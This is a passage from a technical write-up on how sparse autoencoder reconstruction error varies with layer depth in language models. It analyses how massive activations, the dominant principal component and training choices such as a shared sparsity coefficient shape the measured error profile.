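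Weaker pressure towards sparsity in the later layers can't explain the trend in FVU, because it should lower the error there, and the error grows instead. If L0 were the same at every layer, the difference between the early and later layers would probably be larger than in the table. Dead latents don't explain the trend either. Around a fifth of the latents in the first three SAEs are dead, while the SAEs from six layers onwards have none, so the early layers have the lowest errors despite having smaller working dictionaries.

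Prediction loss changes differently from FVU. It stays almost flat between five and nine layers, while FVU rises by more than half. It then gets worse over the last two SAEs, even though FVU improves at the very end. OpenAI found the same mismatch at the end of the network.

Bloom and OpenAI used different sparsity methods, and OpenAI normalized each activation vector while Bloom's penalty acted on activations of different lengths. Their error profiles for the residual stream still agree closely. In both, the error rises through the middle of GPT-2 small, peaks around the tenth layer and drops before the end. The late peak in GPT-2 small is therefore fairly secure, and the middle layers fall between the early and late ones in difficulty.

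### Suites without comparable figures for every layer

Llama Scope could in principle provide an equally complete profile for a much larger model, because its SAEs cover all 32 layers with the same TopK budget. He and colleagues plot their results by layer but do not list the values. Their explained variance also differs from 1 − FVU, because they do not subtract the mean activation before measuring the variation. The average squared length of an activation is

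E‖x‖² = E‖x − x̄‖² + ‖x̄‖²

An SAE can reproduce the mean activation with its fixed offset, without using any latents. Dividing the error by the left-hand side gives an unexplained fraction that makes a layer look easier to reconstruct if its mean activation is large. If the two terms on the right are equal, this fraction is half the FVU. It could rise or fall with depth just because the mean changes, so Delisle and Tan's measurements at three depths are better evidence for Llama 3.1 8B.

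*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) trains a single SAE on the activations from every layer of a model. Each layer's activation is a separate example, reconstructed from up to 32 latents. The training loss is FVU, which keeps layers with long vectors from dominating the loss. With dictionaries 64 times as wide as the residual stream, the average FVU over all layers is between 0.08 and 0.11 for GPT-2 small and five Pythia models, 0.21 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 for Llama 3.2 3B.

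These averages don't show how error varies with depth, and the errors for individual layers appear only in plots. Even a full list of these errors would be hard to interpret. The layers share one dictionary, so a layer could have a high error because most of the latents suit other layers better. Lawson and colleagues also trained separate SAEs for each layer of three Pythia models, but left the last layer out of that comparison. They expected its activations to have a very different structure, since those activations represent only the next-token prediction.

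Lawson and colleagues noticed a sharp change in FVU between layers 4 and 5 of one of these models, Pythia-410M, about a fifth of the way through. An even more abrupt change appears in *qwen3 0.6b SAE*, a hobbyist project on Hugging Face that lists results for the first eight layers of Qwen3-0.6B. Its SAEs have 32,768 latents and an L0 close to 50. Explained variance is 0.70 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 1, then jumps to 0.996 at layer 2 and stays above 0.98 in the remaining layers listed.

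FVU falls about 65-fold after a single layer, probably because something large but simple enters the residual stream there and makes up most of the variance, rather than because the activations become that much easier to reconstruct. An SAE can then score well while missing much of the rest. Massive activations would have this effect. In a model like this, the first two layers would look by far the hardest when measured by FVU, which is neither a peak in the middle nor a rise towards the end.

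### A middle peak in MLP outputs

A small personal study did find that the middle layers of GPT-2 small were the hardest to reconstruct. *Initial experiments with training Multi-Layer Sparse Autoencoders*, a project write-up by the owner of the Weights & Biases account collingray, includes a sweep of 96 SAEs, with eight sparsity penalties at each of the model's twelve layers. The text came from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In a plot of FVU against L0, the curves for the middle layers lie above and to the right of those for the early and final layers.

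The design has an advantage over Bloom's because its eight penalties trace a curve for each layer instead of giving a single point. The author noticed that the curves are higher where the activations are longer, but doubted that length fully explained the difference, because the late layers have longer activations than the early ones and aren't much harder to reconstruct. Length alone also shouldn't raise the curve, because rescaling the activations mostly moves an SAE along it.

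The sweep is limited evidence about the residual stream because it used MLP outputs, which are only part of what each layer adds to the stream. The dictionaries were also very narrow, at 3,072 latents, or four times the input dimension, which the author later called "far too small". With so few latents, a layer may have a high error because it represents many different features across the text, even if only a few are active on any one token. TinyStories also covers a limited range of subjects, so the profile might change on more varied text.

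Still, the result agrees with OpenAI's sweep of GPT-2 small, in which the error peaked around layer 6 for attention and MLP outputs but not for the residual stream. The two studies agree despite using different text, widths and sparsity methods, so the middle peak in that model's MLP outputs is probably real. None of the total FVU figures for the residual stream show a middle peak. The error rises towards the end in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, and in GPT-2 small it rises until shortly before the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B the error dips in the middle, while in Gemma 2 9B it dips with narrow SAEs and rises with wide ones.

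## Can massive activations create or hide the pattern?

Massive activations can do both. In many models, these few enormous values account for most of the variance in the layers between the early ones and the last ones. An SAE that reconstructs them well has a low total FVU even if it reconstructs everything else badly, which can hide a peak in the middle. An SAE trained without them can fail completely on the tokens where they occur, which can create a false peak. Excluding them from the measurement changes the ranking of layers by error in several models. The middle layer becomes the hardest of the three measured in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, and it roughly ties with the late layer in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is still the easiest.

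### Where massive activations come from

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta model, a short text has about 40,000 values at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest can exceed 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. The massive values always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token.

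The model depends on these values, but mostly as constants. Setting the four values to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five standard tests from 69 to 37 percent. Setting each value to its own average over many texts left the accuracy unchanged.

The main known role of massive activations is in attention. An attention head's weights across tokens must add up to one, so they can't all be zero. Many heads put most of their weight on a token that carries little information, usually the first. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in the layers after massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them.

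Massive activations are confined to the layers between the early and the final ones. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how this happens in the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream. Later blocks only add to the stream, and their contributions in those dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the extreme values persist. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP block of the seventh layer writes the massive activations, and the MLP blocks of the last two layers cancel them.

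The first token is special because it can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, whatever follows. In LLaMA2-7B, this moves the token's vector towards a direction s to which one early MLP block responds very strongly. For an input h, the block's output in an affected dimension is approximately

output ≈ c (s · h)²

where c is a very large constant. A vector that lines up with s gets an enormous output, and most other vectors get almost none. In the seven models they tested, over 98 percent of the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first.

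*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer and that their direction then stays stable. But *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation based on a few dominant eigenvalues, like the one above, holds for only a small number of models. It finds instead that a single channel in the MLP block's input controls whether massive activations appear. This dispute is about what triggers the block, so it makes little difference to which layers of an SAE suite are affected.

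The architecture has more effect on massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that normalizing the output of each block, as well as its input, reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The model with both normalizations predicted text slightly better and still had attention sinks. According to Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma 2 also normalizes both the input and the output of every block. This may be why massive activations dominate its middle layers less than those of most other models.

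### One direction with most of the variance

A single very long vector is enough to give a whole set of activations a dominant direction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove this for the activations of one text. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Some direction then has at least this share of the total squared length:

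(M + αR) / (M + R)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. Suppose a text has 128 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. If we set the length of the others to one, M is 10,000 and R is 127, so the share is at least 98.7 percent even if α is zero.

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction with the most variance after subtracting the mean activation. Subtracting the mean changes little in this example because the first token is only one of 128, so its activation shifts the mean by less than 1 percent of that activation's length.

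Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause by removing what the first layer's MLP block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector was then at most about twice as long as the others, and the variance no longer collapsed onto one direction. They hypothesize that the collapse happens in the middle layers because early layers are needed to gather context and late layers are needed to prepare the prediction.

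Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance (w₁) at every layer of Pythia-160M. The last column, calculated from w₁, shows how many times larger the FVU becomes when we leave out PC1, assuming the SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly.

| Position in Pythia-160M | PC1's share of variance (w₁) | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5% | 1.1 |
| Layer 0 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Layer 1 | 21% | 1.3 |
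| Layer 2 | 59% | 2.5 |
| Layer 3 | 93% | 14 |
| Layer 4 | 93% | 15 |
| Layer 5 | 93% | 14 |
| Layer 6 | 92% | 13 |
| Layer 7 | 91% | 11 |
| Layer 8 | 87% | 8 |
| Layer 9 | 78% | 5 |
| Layer 10 | 45% | 1.8 |
| Layer 11 | 64% | 2.8 |
| After final normalization | 6% | 1.1 |

In three untrained copies of the same model, PC1 accounts for only 4 to 5 percent of the variance at every layer, so its dominance in the trained model is learned. Pythia-1.4B has a similar profile to the trained model, with PC1 accounting for about 93 percent of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11 percent at the last layer.

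### How PC1 lowers the measured error

The last column of the table follows from splitting the reconstruction error into two parts. One part lies along PC1 and the other is perpendicular to it, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole error. If V is the total variance, PC1 has w₁V of it and all the other directions together have (1 − w₁)V. Dividing each part of the error by the variance in the same directions gives two separate FVUs:

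FVU along PC1 = E‖error along PC1‖² / (w₁V)

content FVU = E‖error outside PC1‖² / ((1 − w₁)V)

Total FVU is their weighted average:

total FVU = w₁ × FVU along PC1 + (1 − w₁) × content FVU

When the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, the first term is close to zero, which leaves

content FVU ≈ total FVU / (1 − w₁)

Suppose PC1 accounts for half the variance at a middle layer, so w₁ = 0.5, and the SAE has a total FVU of 0.15. The content FVU is then 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30. Now suppose a late layer has no dominant direction and an FVU of 0.25. The middle layer looks much easier to reconstruct by total FVU, but the SAE misses a larger fraction of the variance outside PC1 there.

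SAEs reconstruct PC1 very well if their training data includes massive activations. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on middle layers, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3 percent of the total error. Total FVU can therefore be far lower than content FVU. For Qwen-2.5-7B, total FVU was 0.0004 and content FVU was 0.33.

This usually makes a middle peak harder to find. If SAEs on Pythia-160M had a content FVU of 0.15 at every layer, their total FVU would be about 0.14 at layer 0, 0.01 at layer 4 and 0.08 at layer 10. Total FVU would be much lower in the middle even though the content was equally hard to reconstruct at every layer.

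The same arithmetic could explain why total FVU fell from 0.26 to 0.004 in a single layer in the hobbyist results for Qwen3-0.6B. If the content FVU stayed at 0.26, PC1's share would have to rise to about 98 percent, which is normal for a model with massive activations.

### The order of the layers without PC1

Delisle and Tan calculated content FVU for the same released SAEs whose total FVU showed no middle peak. The table uses the narrowest SAEs, at the higher L0 where there are two. The number in brackets is the ratio of content FVU to total FVU.

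| Model | Width | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16k | 0.197 (1.06) | 0.257 (1.25) | 0.259 (1.04) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16k | 0.236 (1.04) | 0.282 (1.56) | 0.263 (1.05) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16k | 0.130 (2.12) | 0.274 (2.20) | 0.273 (1.36) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32k | 0.411 (1.02) | 0.378 (1.02) | 0.443 (1.06) |

In Gemma 2 9B, the middle layer is the easiest of the three to reconstruct by total FVU, at 0.181, but the hardest by content FVU, even though its SAE uses slightly more latents than the other two. The late layer would need only about 91 latents per token to reach the same content FVU of 0.282, compared with 127 at the middle layer.

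In Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, the clear rise from the middle layer to the late one disappears, but the early layer is still much easier to reconstruct than both. These two models therefore support the claim that middle layers are harder than early ones, but not that they are harder than late ones.

At equal L0, the Gemma 2 results shift slightly further towards a peak in the middle layers. The estimates below are again interpolated to an L0 of 70.

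| Model | Width | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16k | 0.202 | 0.268 | 0.261 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65k | 0.152 | 0.224 | 0.210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16k | 0.264 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131k | 0.164 | 0.259 | 0.214 |

The middle layer now has the highest error in all four rows. In Gemma 2 9B, its error is 10 percent higher than the late layer's with the narrow dictionary and 21 percent higher with the wide one. In Gemma 2 2B, the differences are only 3 and 6 percent, and a second training run might change them. The wide SAEs for Gemma 3 1B also have a higher content FVU at the middle layer (0.248) than at the late one (0.232), at nearly the same L0.

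Llama 3.1 8B is the exception. PC1 accounts for so little of the variance in these measurements that removing it hardly changes the results, and the middle layer remains the easiest to reconstruct at both widths.

### Qwen3-8B with and without a few extreme tokens

To keep training stable, Alibaba's Qwen Team instead removed activations with extremely large norms from the training data for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. These activations were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. The team does not give the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm.

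The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 50. The filtered figures use the lowest cutoff.

| Measurement | Layer 7 | Layer 18 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of variance, all tokens | 99.7% | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| Total FVU, all tokens | 1.021 | 0.225 | 0.074 |
| Content FVU, all tokens | 178 | 20.8 | 0.295 |
| Total FVU, extreme tokens removed | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.284 |

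With the extreme tokens removed, the middle layer is clearly the hardest of the three to reconstruct. The order is the same with k = 100, where the FVUs are 0.208, 0.277 and 0.242. This is probably the best evidence for a middle peak in any of the released suites, because the three SAEs have the same width and k, and PC1 has only 3 to 8 percent of the remaining variance, so the comparison needs no correction for it.

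The same SAEs give a very different pattern when all tokens are included, with the early layer by far the hardest to reconstruct and the late layer the easiest. The filter removes only about 0.8 percent of tokens, or close to one per 128-token passage, so most of the removed tokens are probably first tokens. The SAEs were trained on few or no vectors like these, and at layer 7 the total error is larger than if the SAE always predicted the mean.

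Content FVU does not fix this problem. It removes the error along PC1, but the SAE also reconstructs extreme tokens badly in other directions. Those errors are huge compared with the small variance of ordinary tokens outside PC1, so content FVU can reach 178. The correction works only for SAEs that reconstruct massive activations reasonably well, and for other SAEs we have to exclude the extreme tokens.

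The choice of cutoff matters at layer 30 but not at layers 7 and 18. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removes nothing, while a cutoff of 10 times removes about the same share of tokens as at the other layers. So the extreme vectors are between 10 and 20 times as long as a typical vector at layer 30, and more than 20 times as long at the earlier layers. The smaller ratio at layer 30 also helps explain why PC1's share can fall before the last layers cancel the massive activations. Ordinary vectors get longer with depth, so massive activations that stay the same size make up less of the variance.

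### Other ways to correct for massive activations

The simplest correction is to leave out the first token of each text, but it works only in some models. Delisle and Tan found that it reduces PC1's share from 97 to 4 percent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share falls only from 96 to 92 percent, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays above 99 percent, because other tokens have massive activations too.

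Even in Llama, the result depends on the start-of-text token. Without that token, PC1's share is still 91 percent after leaving out the first position. Lieberum and colleagues excluded start, end and padding tokens when they trained Gemma Scope, and Delisle and Tan did the same when they evaluated the Gemma and Llama SAEs. These exclusions are why the ratios for those releases are close to one or two rather than in the tens or hundreds.

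A second option is to normalize each activation vector separately, as Gao and colleagues did, so that long vectors don't dominate the error. For the same OpenAI dictionary on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, content FVU is 10.9 times total FVU in the original activations and 1.03 times after normalization.

OpenAI's error profile for GPT-2 small uses normalized activations, so massive activations are unlikely to explain why the middle layers look easier to reconstruct than the late ones.

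The length of the evaluation text also matters, because first tokens make up a smaller fraction of longer passages. For the released Pythia-160M SAE on layer 6, lengthening passages from 128 to 2,049 tokens cut PC1's share from 88 to 33 percent. Total FVU rose almost fivefold, but content FVU only fell from 0.194 to 0.178. This stability is a good reason to prefer content FVU when comparing studies that use different passage lengths.

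### Changing the training as well as the measurement

Massive activations could also make the middle layers actually harder to reconstruct, by using up latents. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents (k = 64) on directions partly aligned with PC1, which leaves almost none for the rest of the vector.

To test how much this increases the error, Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output afterwards. Content FVU fell by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 percent in the eight other models tested, including 1.2 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 0.8 percent in Gemma 2 9B. So in most models, massive activations distort the measurement of the error much more than they increase the error. An improvement of about 1 percent at the middle layer would not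 remove the 10 percent gap between the middle and late layers of Gemma 2 9B.

Filtering out extreme vectors during training has little benefit for ordinary tokens. Their content FVU fell only from 0.136 to 0.134 in GPT-2, and it rose from 0.278 to 0.343 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Filtering also makes the SAE unreliable on the excluded tokens. When Delisle and Tan tested the filtered SAEs on all tokens, total FVU was 3.5 for the middle layer of GPT-2 and 6.4 for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.09 and 0.17 on tokens below the cutoff.

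The clearest way massive activations could create a middle peak is if a study filters them out of its training data but not its evaluation data. Errors would then be enormous in the layers that have massive activations and normal at the ends of the network, which lack them.

A more thorough alternative is whitening, which rescales the activations so that every principal component has roughly the same variance. This prevents any one direction from dominating the training loss. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced content FVU by 39 percent compared with a standard SAE, slightly more than removing PC1 did. But total FVU rose to 2.4 times the standard value, because the training loss gave less weight to PC1. The result of a comparison across layers would therefore depend on whether it used content FVU or total FVU.

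Splice loss, the prediction loss with SAEs inserted into the model, seems much less sensitive to massive activations. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan measured splice losses of 3.25, 3.23 and 3.67 for standard SAEs at layers 3, 12 and 23. Removing PC1 before training changed each loss by about 0.01 or less. By this measure, the last layer is the hardest of the three with or without PC1 removed.

### Is it fair to leave PC1 out?

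The model relies on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along PC1 with the overall average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same along a random direction raised it only to 2.59. An SAE that failed to reconstruct PC1 would be useless as a replacement for the activations, so total FVU should include PC1.

The argument for leaving PC1 out is that it usually carries little information about the text. Delisle and Tan also replaced each token's PC1 value with the average for its position, which keeps the spike at the first token but removes differences between texts. The loss then returned almost exactly to normal in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma 2 models. Llama's loss was 2.60 originally, 4.61 when they used the overall average and 2.60 when they used the average for each position. With PC1 included, an SAE can lower its total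 FVU by reproducing what is close to a constant.

This argument is weaker for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the average by position still gave a loss of 4.44. The model's massive activations also occur after the first token, so their positions may vary from text to text. In that case PC1 carries information, at least about which tokens have a spike.

At the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, PC1 accounted for at least 36 percent of the variance even though the evaluation had excluded the special tokens. (This minimum follows from the ratio of 1.56, because the error along PC1 can't be negative.) At the early and late layers, the minimum is about 4 to 5 percent. PC1's large share at the middle layer could come from massive activations at ordinary tokens, or from a direction that represents something about the text.

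The distinction matters because removing any large direction that the SAE reconstructs well raises the FVU, especially where that direction is largest. If PC1 in Gemma 2 9B represents real content, the reversal comes partly from discarding the content that the SAE captured best.

This objection doesn't apply to the results for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In both, leaving out a few tokens makes PC1 a small part of the variance at the middle layer, so total and content FVU nearly agree. The middle layer is the hardest of the three to reconstruct in Qwen3-8B and the easiest in Llama 3.1 8B, a difference that massive activations can't explain.

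## Can training choices produce the pattern?

Training choices can make the middle layers look harder to reconstruct than they are, but most of them make the error rise or fall from the first layer to the last rather than peak in the middle. The main exception is using the same sparsity coefficient (λ) for every layer. This can give a middle layer more active latents and a larger error than its neighbours even when they all have the same number of active features. Dictionary width and the choice of L0 can also affect the middle layers differently from the rest.

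### What a shared λ does

Suppose an activation is a sum of components, each of them a direction of length one multiplied by a size a, and suppose the directions are orthogonal. Leaving a component out then adds a² to the squared error and changes nothing else. If we call a² the component's energy, the training loss becomes

loss = total energy left out + λ × number of components kept

Keeping one more component lowers the first term by a² and raises the second by λ, so a latent is worth using only if

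a² > λ

In Gemma Scope, the activations at each layer have a mean squared norm of one, so the energies of the components on an average token add up to one, and λ is a fraction of that total. At a λ of 0.0006, a component is left out unless it accounts for more than 0.06 percent of the squared norm. If the mean activation is close to zero, the total energy left out equals the FVU.

The table applies this rule to three made-up layers. Each has 60 active components per token and a total energy of one, and λ is 0.012.

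| Layer | Energies of the 60 components | L0 with λ = 0.012 | FVU with λ = 0.012 | FVU with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 0.04 and 40 of 0.005 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 60 of 1/60 (about 0.017) | 60 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 30 of 0.022 and 30 of about 0.011 | 30 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

In layer A, training keeps the 20 large components and drops the 40 small ones, which leaves an FVU of 0.20. In layer B, every component is just large enough to keep, so the SAE uses 60 latents and reconstructs the activation perfectly. Which layer looks harder depends on the metric, since layer A has the higher FVU and layer B has the higher L0, although both have 60 active components.

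Layer B is harder than layer A to reconstruct with few latents. With a fixed TopK budget of k = 20, its error is more than three times layer A's, and its sparsity-fidelity curve is higher at every L0 below 60. This is because layer B's energy is spread evenly across its components, so no small subset captures most of it.

Layer C most closely matches the claim about middle layers. Half of its components are above λ and half are just below it, so it uses 50 percent more latents than layer A and still has a larger error. If a model's early and late layers were like A and its middle layers were like C, researchers would measure what the claim predicts, but they would be wrong to conclude that more features are active in the middle.

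The ranking of layers by FVU also depends on λ. Raising λ to 0.02 changes nothing in layers A and C, but in layer B it removes every component and raises the FVU from 0 to 1. Real activations have a wide range of energies, so the change would be more gradual. Even so, two studies that each used one λ for all layers, but chose different values, could still report the largest error in different layers.

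A shared λ can therefore produce a peak in the middle layers if energies are distributed differently there. The shared λ sets the point on each layer's curve but doesn't move the curve. Training SAEs with several values of λ and comparing layers at equal L0 removes the effect.

The orthogonal example leaves out superposition. If two active directions overlap with a cosine of ρ, dropping one adds only a²(1 − ρ²) to the error, because the other latent can reconstruct the shared part. At a cosine of 0.5, keeping both reduces the error by 25 percent less than in the orthogonal case. Layers whose active features overlap more would therefore settle at a lower L0 for the same λ. Massive activations have a similar effect through the normalization. Delisle and Tan found that they can put up to 99.9 percent of the variance on PC1. After normalization, the other components then have very little energy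 to exceed λ.

### Learning rate, bandwidth and training length

Lieberum and colleagues trained every SAE in Gemma Scope with the same learning rate and threshold bandwidth. A latent's contribution to L0 jumps from zero to one at its threshold, so they could not use an ordinary gradient there. They instead estimated the gradient from activations close to the threshold, and the bandwidth sets how close those activations must be.

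A large bandwidth gives steady but biased estimates, which produce SAEs that are sparse but reconstruct less well. A very small one gives estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE isn't sparse. Lieberum and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.001 after testing several layers and sites. In the orthogonal example, a latent's threshold would settle at the square root of λ, or about 0.024 for a λ of 0.0006, so the bandwidth is around 4 percent of the threshold. The bandwidth could raise the error in the middle layers if their activations were unusually distributed near the thresholds, but the tests across layers make a large effect unlikely.

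A shared learning rate is a similar case. In GPT-2 small, the best rate varied by layer and location within a factor of two, so a shared rate within that range is off by at most a factor of two. That is modest compared with the fourfold difference Gao and colleagues found between the best rate for reaching the lowest error with a given amount of compute and the lower rate that is best for training an SAE to convergence. A shared rate could produce the pattern only if the best rate in the middle layers differed from the best rates at both ends of the network. Gao and colleagues don't describe how the best rate changes with depth.

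Stopping training too early is more likely to raise reconstruction error in the early layers than to create a peak in the middle, because SAEs on earlier layers converge more slowly. It could create a middle peak only if SAEs converged most slowly there, and Gao and colleagues don't report that.

In GPT-2 small, the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as its width to the power of 0.6. An SAE with four times as many latents therefore needs about 2.3 times as many tokens, and one with eight times as many needs about 3.5 times. Google trained both of these wider sizes on only twice as many tokens as its narrowest SAEs. If the same relationship holds for Gemma 2, the wider SAEs received a smaller share of the tokens they need.

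In Gemma 2 9B, a wider dictionary reduced the error most at the early layer, which made the middle layer look harder to reconstruct by comparison. Incomplete training should have limited that improvement, because convergence is slowest at the early layer. The extra latents are therefore a better explanation for the improvement than the extra training text.

### Width and dead latents

Using the same autoencoder width at every layer can make reconstruction worse in the middle layers if their features are the most varied, because the autoencoders there may have too few latents.

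In the three Gemma models with released SAEs measured at two widths, the middle layers benefited least from the wider dictionary. This is some evidence against a shortage of latents as the cause of their high errors, because we might expect layers short of latents to benefit most. The middle layers may still have so many rare features that even the wider dictionaries cover few of them.

Dead latents reduce an SAE's usable width. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents could die without countermeasures. They greatly reduced the problem by initializing each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction and adding a loss that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error. With both methods, only 7 percent of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. Gemma Scope uses the same initialization.

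We can estimate how much dead latents matter from the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs. One part of the error depends on both width (n) and k, and the other depends only on k. The part that width can reduce is proportional to n raised to the power

−0.017 − 0.042 × ln k

At k = 32 this exponent is about −0.16. If dead latents act like missing ones, losing a fifth of the dictionary raises that part of the error by about 4 percent, and losing nine tenths raises it by about 45 percent. A few dead latents have little effect, but a layer where most latents are dead could look much harder to reconstruct than it is.

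Dead latents would make the middle layers harder to reconstruct than the others only if most of them were in those layers. In Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, most were in the early layers.

### L1 penalties and the length of activations

Bloom's SAEs and other older ones use an L1 penalty (λ times the sum of the latents' activations). For a single orthogonal component of size a, training chooses the activation f that minimizes

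(a − f)² + λf

The best choice is f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore removes small components and shrinks the rest by λ/2, which adds λ²/4 to the squared error for each active latent.

Both effects are fixed in size, so they matter less in later layers, where activations have larger norms. A shared L1 penalty therefore pushes L0 up and FVU down towards the end of the network. It would produce a mid-network peak in L0 only if activation norms were largest there.

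*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* tested a correction for the length of the input vectors in SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 small. In ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty, the norm of the latent activations tended to be larger at layers with longer inputs. The modified SAE limits each latent's activation to between 0 and 1 and adjusts the reconstruction loss for the average input length at each layer. With these changes, the norm of the latent activations was no longer related to input length, but it still rose and then fell across the layers.

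In the modified SAEs this norm is close to L0, so length alone probably doesn't explain why SAEs use more latents on the MLP outputs of middle layers. The post suggests that activations are more discrete near the ends of the network, where they represent the current token or a prediction of the next one, but does not test this. The result is consistent with the middle-layer peak in error that OpenAI found for MLP outputs, but it is not evidence about error itself or about the residual stream. A shared penalty could also produce the same rise and fall if energy were spread more evenly across the components in the middle layers.

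### Which L0 to compare at

Comparing layers at equal L0 avoids the main problem with a shared λ, but it requires more control over training because the relationship between λ and L0 is nonlinear and depends on the model (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026). *SynthSAEBench* therefore adjusts λ automatically during training, based on the difference between a running average of L0 and the target. Each layer can then have a different λ but the same L0.

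*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an SAE recovers the model's features only when its L0 is set close to the number of active features. The paper tests this on artificial activations built from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, it learned mixtures of correlated features, and its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that used the true features as its latents at the same L0.

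Their smaller example shows why mixing helps. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent per token. Feature 1 is active alone on 40 percent of tokens, both features are active on another 40 percent, and neither is active on the rest. If each feature has size 1, a latent that matches feature 1 has an average squared error of 0.40, because it misses feature 2 whenever both are active. A latent that mixes features 1 and 2 in a ratio of 60 to 40 has an average squared error of 0.15. It is less accurate when feature 1 is active alone, but it captures most of the activation when both are active.

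At a low L0, the error depends on how often features occur together, as well as on their number and energy. A layer with strongly correlated features can look easier to reconstruct because latents that mix those features still reconstruct them well. A low k shared by all layers would therefore produce a peak in error in the middle layers if correlations were weakest there, or hide one if they were strongest.

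To estimate a suitable L0 for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the latents' directions overlap, by averaging the absolute cosine between every pair of decoder directions. This average rises when many latents contain some of the same feature, and in the artificial data it is lowest at the true L0. They also check how well small sets of latents predict known properties of a text, which should work best when the latents aren't mixtures.

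In Gemma 2 2B, both methods give a suitable L0 of around 200 at layer 5, about a quarter of the way through the model. At layer 12, halfway through, the estimate is 200 to 250. A large difference in suitable L0 between the early and middle layers therefore seems unlikely, but the estimates are rough. At layer 5 the average overlap is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They also plot results for layer 20 but do not name a suitable L0 for it, and testing every layer would have taken too much compute.

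If these estimates are roughly right, most comparisons between layers use too few active latents per token. OpenAI's sweep of GPT-2 small used 32, and the interpolated comparisons for Gemma 2 were at an L0 of 70. These results show how well a small number of latents can reconstruct each layer. They are weaker evidence of how many features each layer contains, and the layers might rank differently at an L0 of 200. Google has released SAEs with an L0 above 200 at several layers, so researchers could test this without training new ones.

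One could also let training find the right L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the artificial data, a wide range of λ values led to an L0 close to 11. Layer A in the table would similarly keep 20 components at any λ between 0.005 and 0.04, because none of its components has an energy in that range. If real layers had a similar gap between important and unimportant components, the L0 reached with a shared λ would be a useful measurement of each layer. Gemma Scope's SAEs show no obvious sign of such a gap, since their L0 ranges from 21 to 395 at a single layer.

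*AdaptiveK* (2025) instead adjusts k for each input. A linear probe estimates the text's complexity from the activation, and more complex inputs get more latents. Researchers choose the minimum and maximum k in advance, and the complexity score determines where each input's k falls between them, so the method does not estimate a suitable L0 for each layer. A higher average k at one layer could reflect how the scores are distributed there rather than a need for more latents.

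### Transformers with random weights as a control

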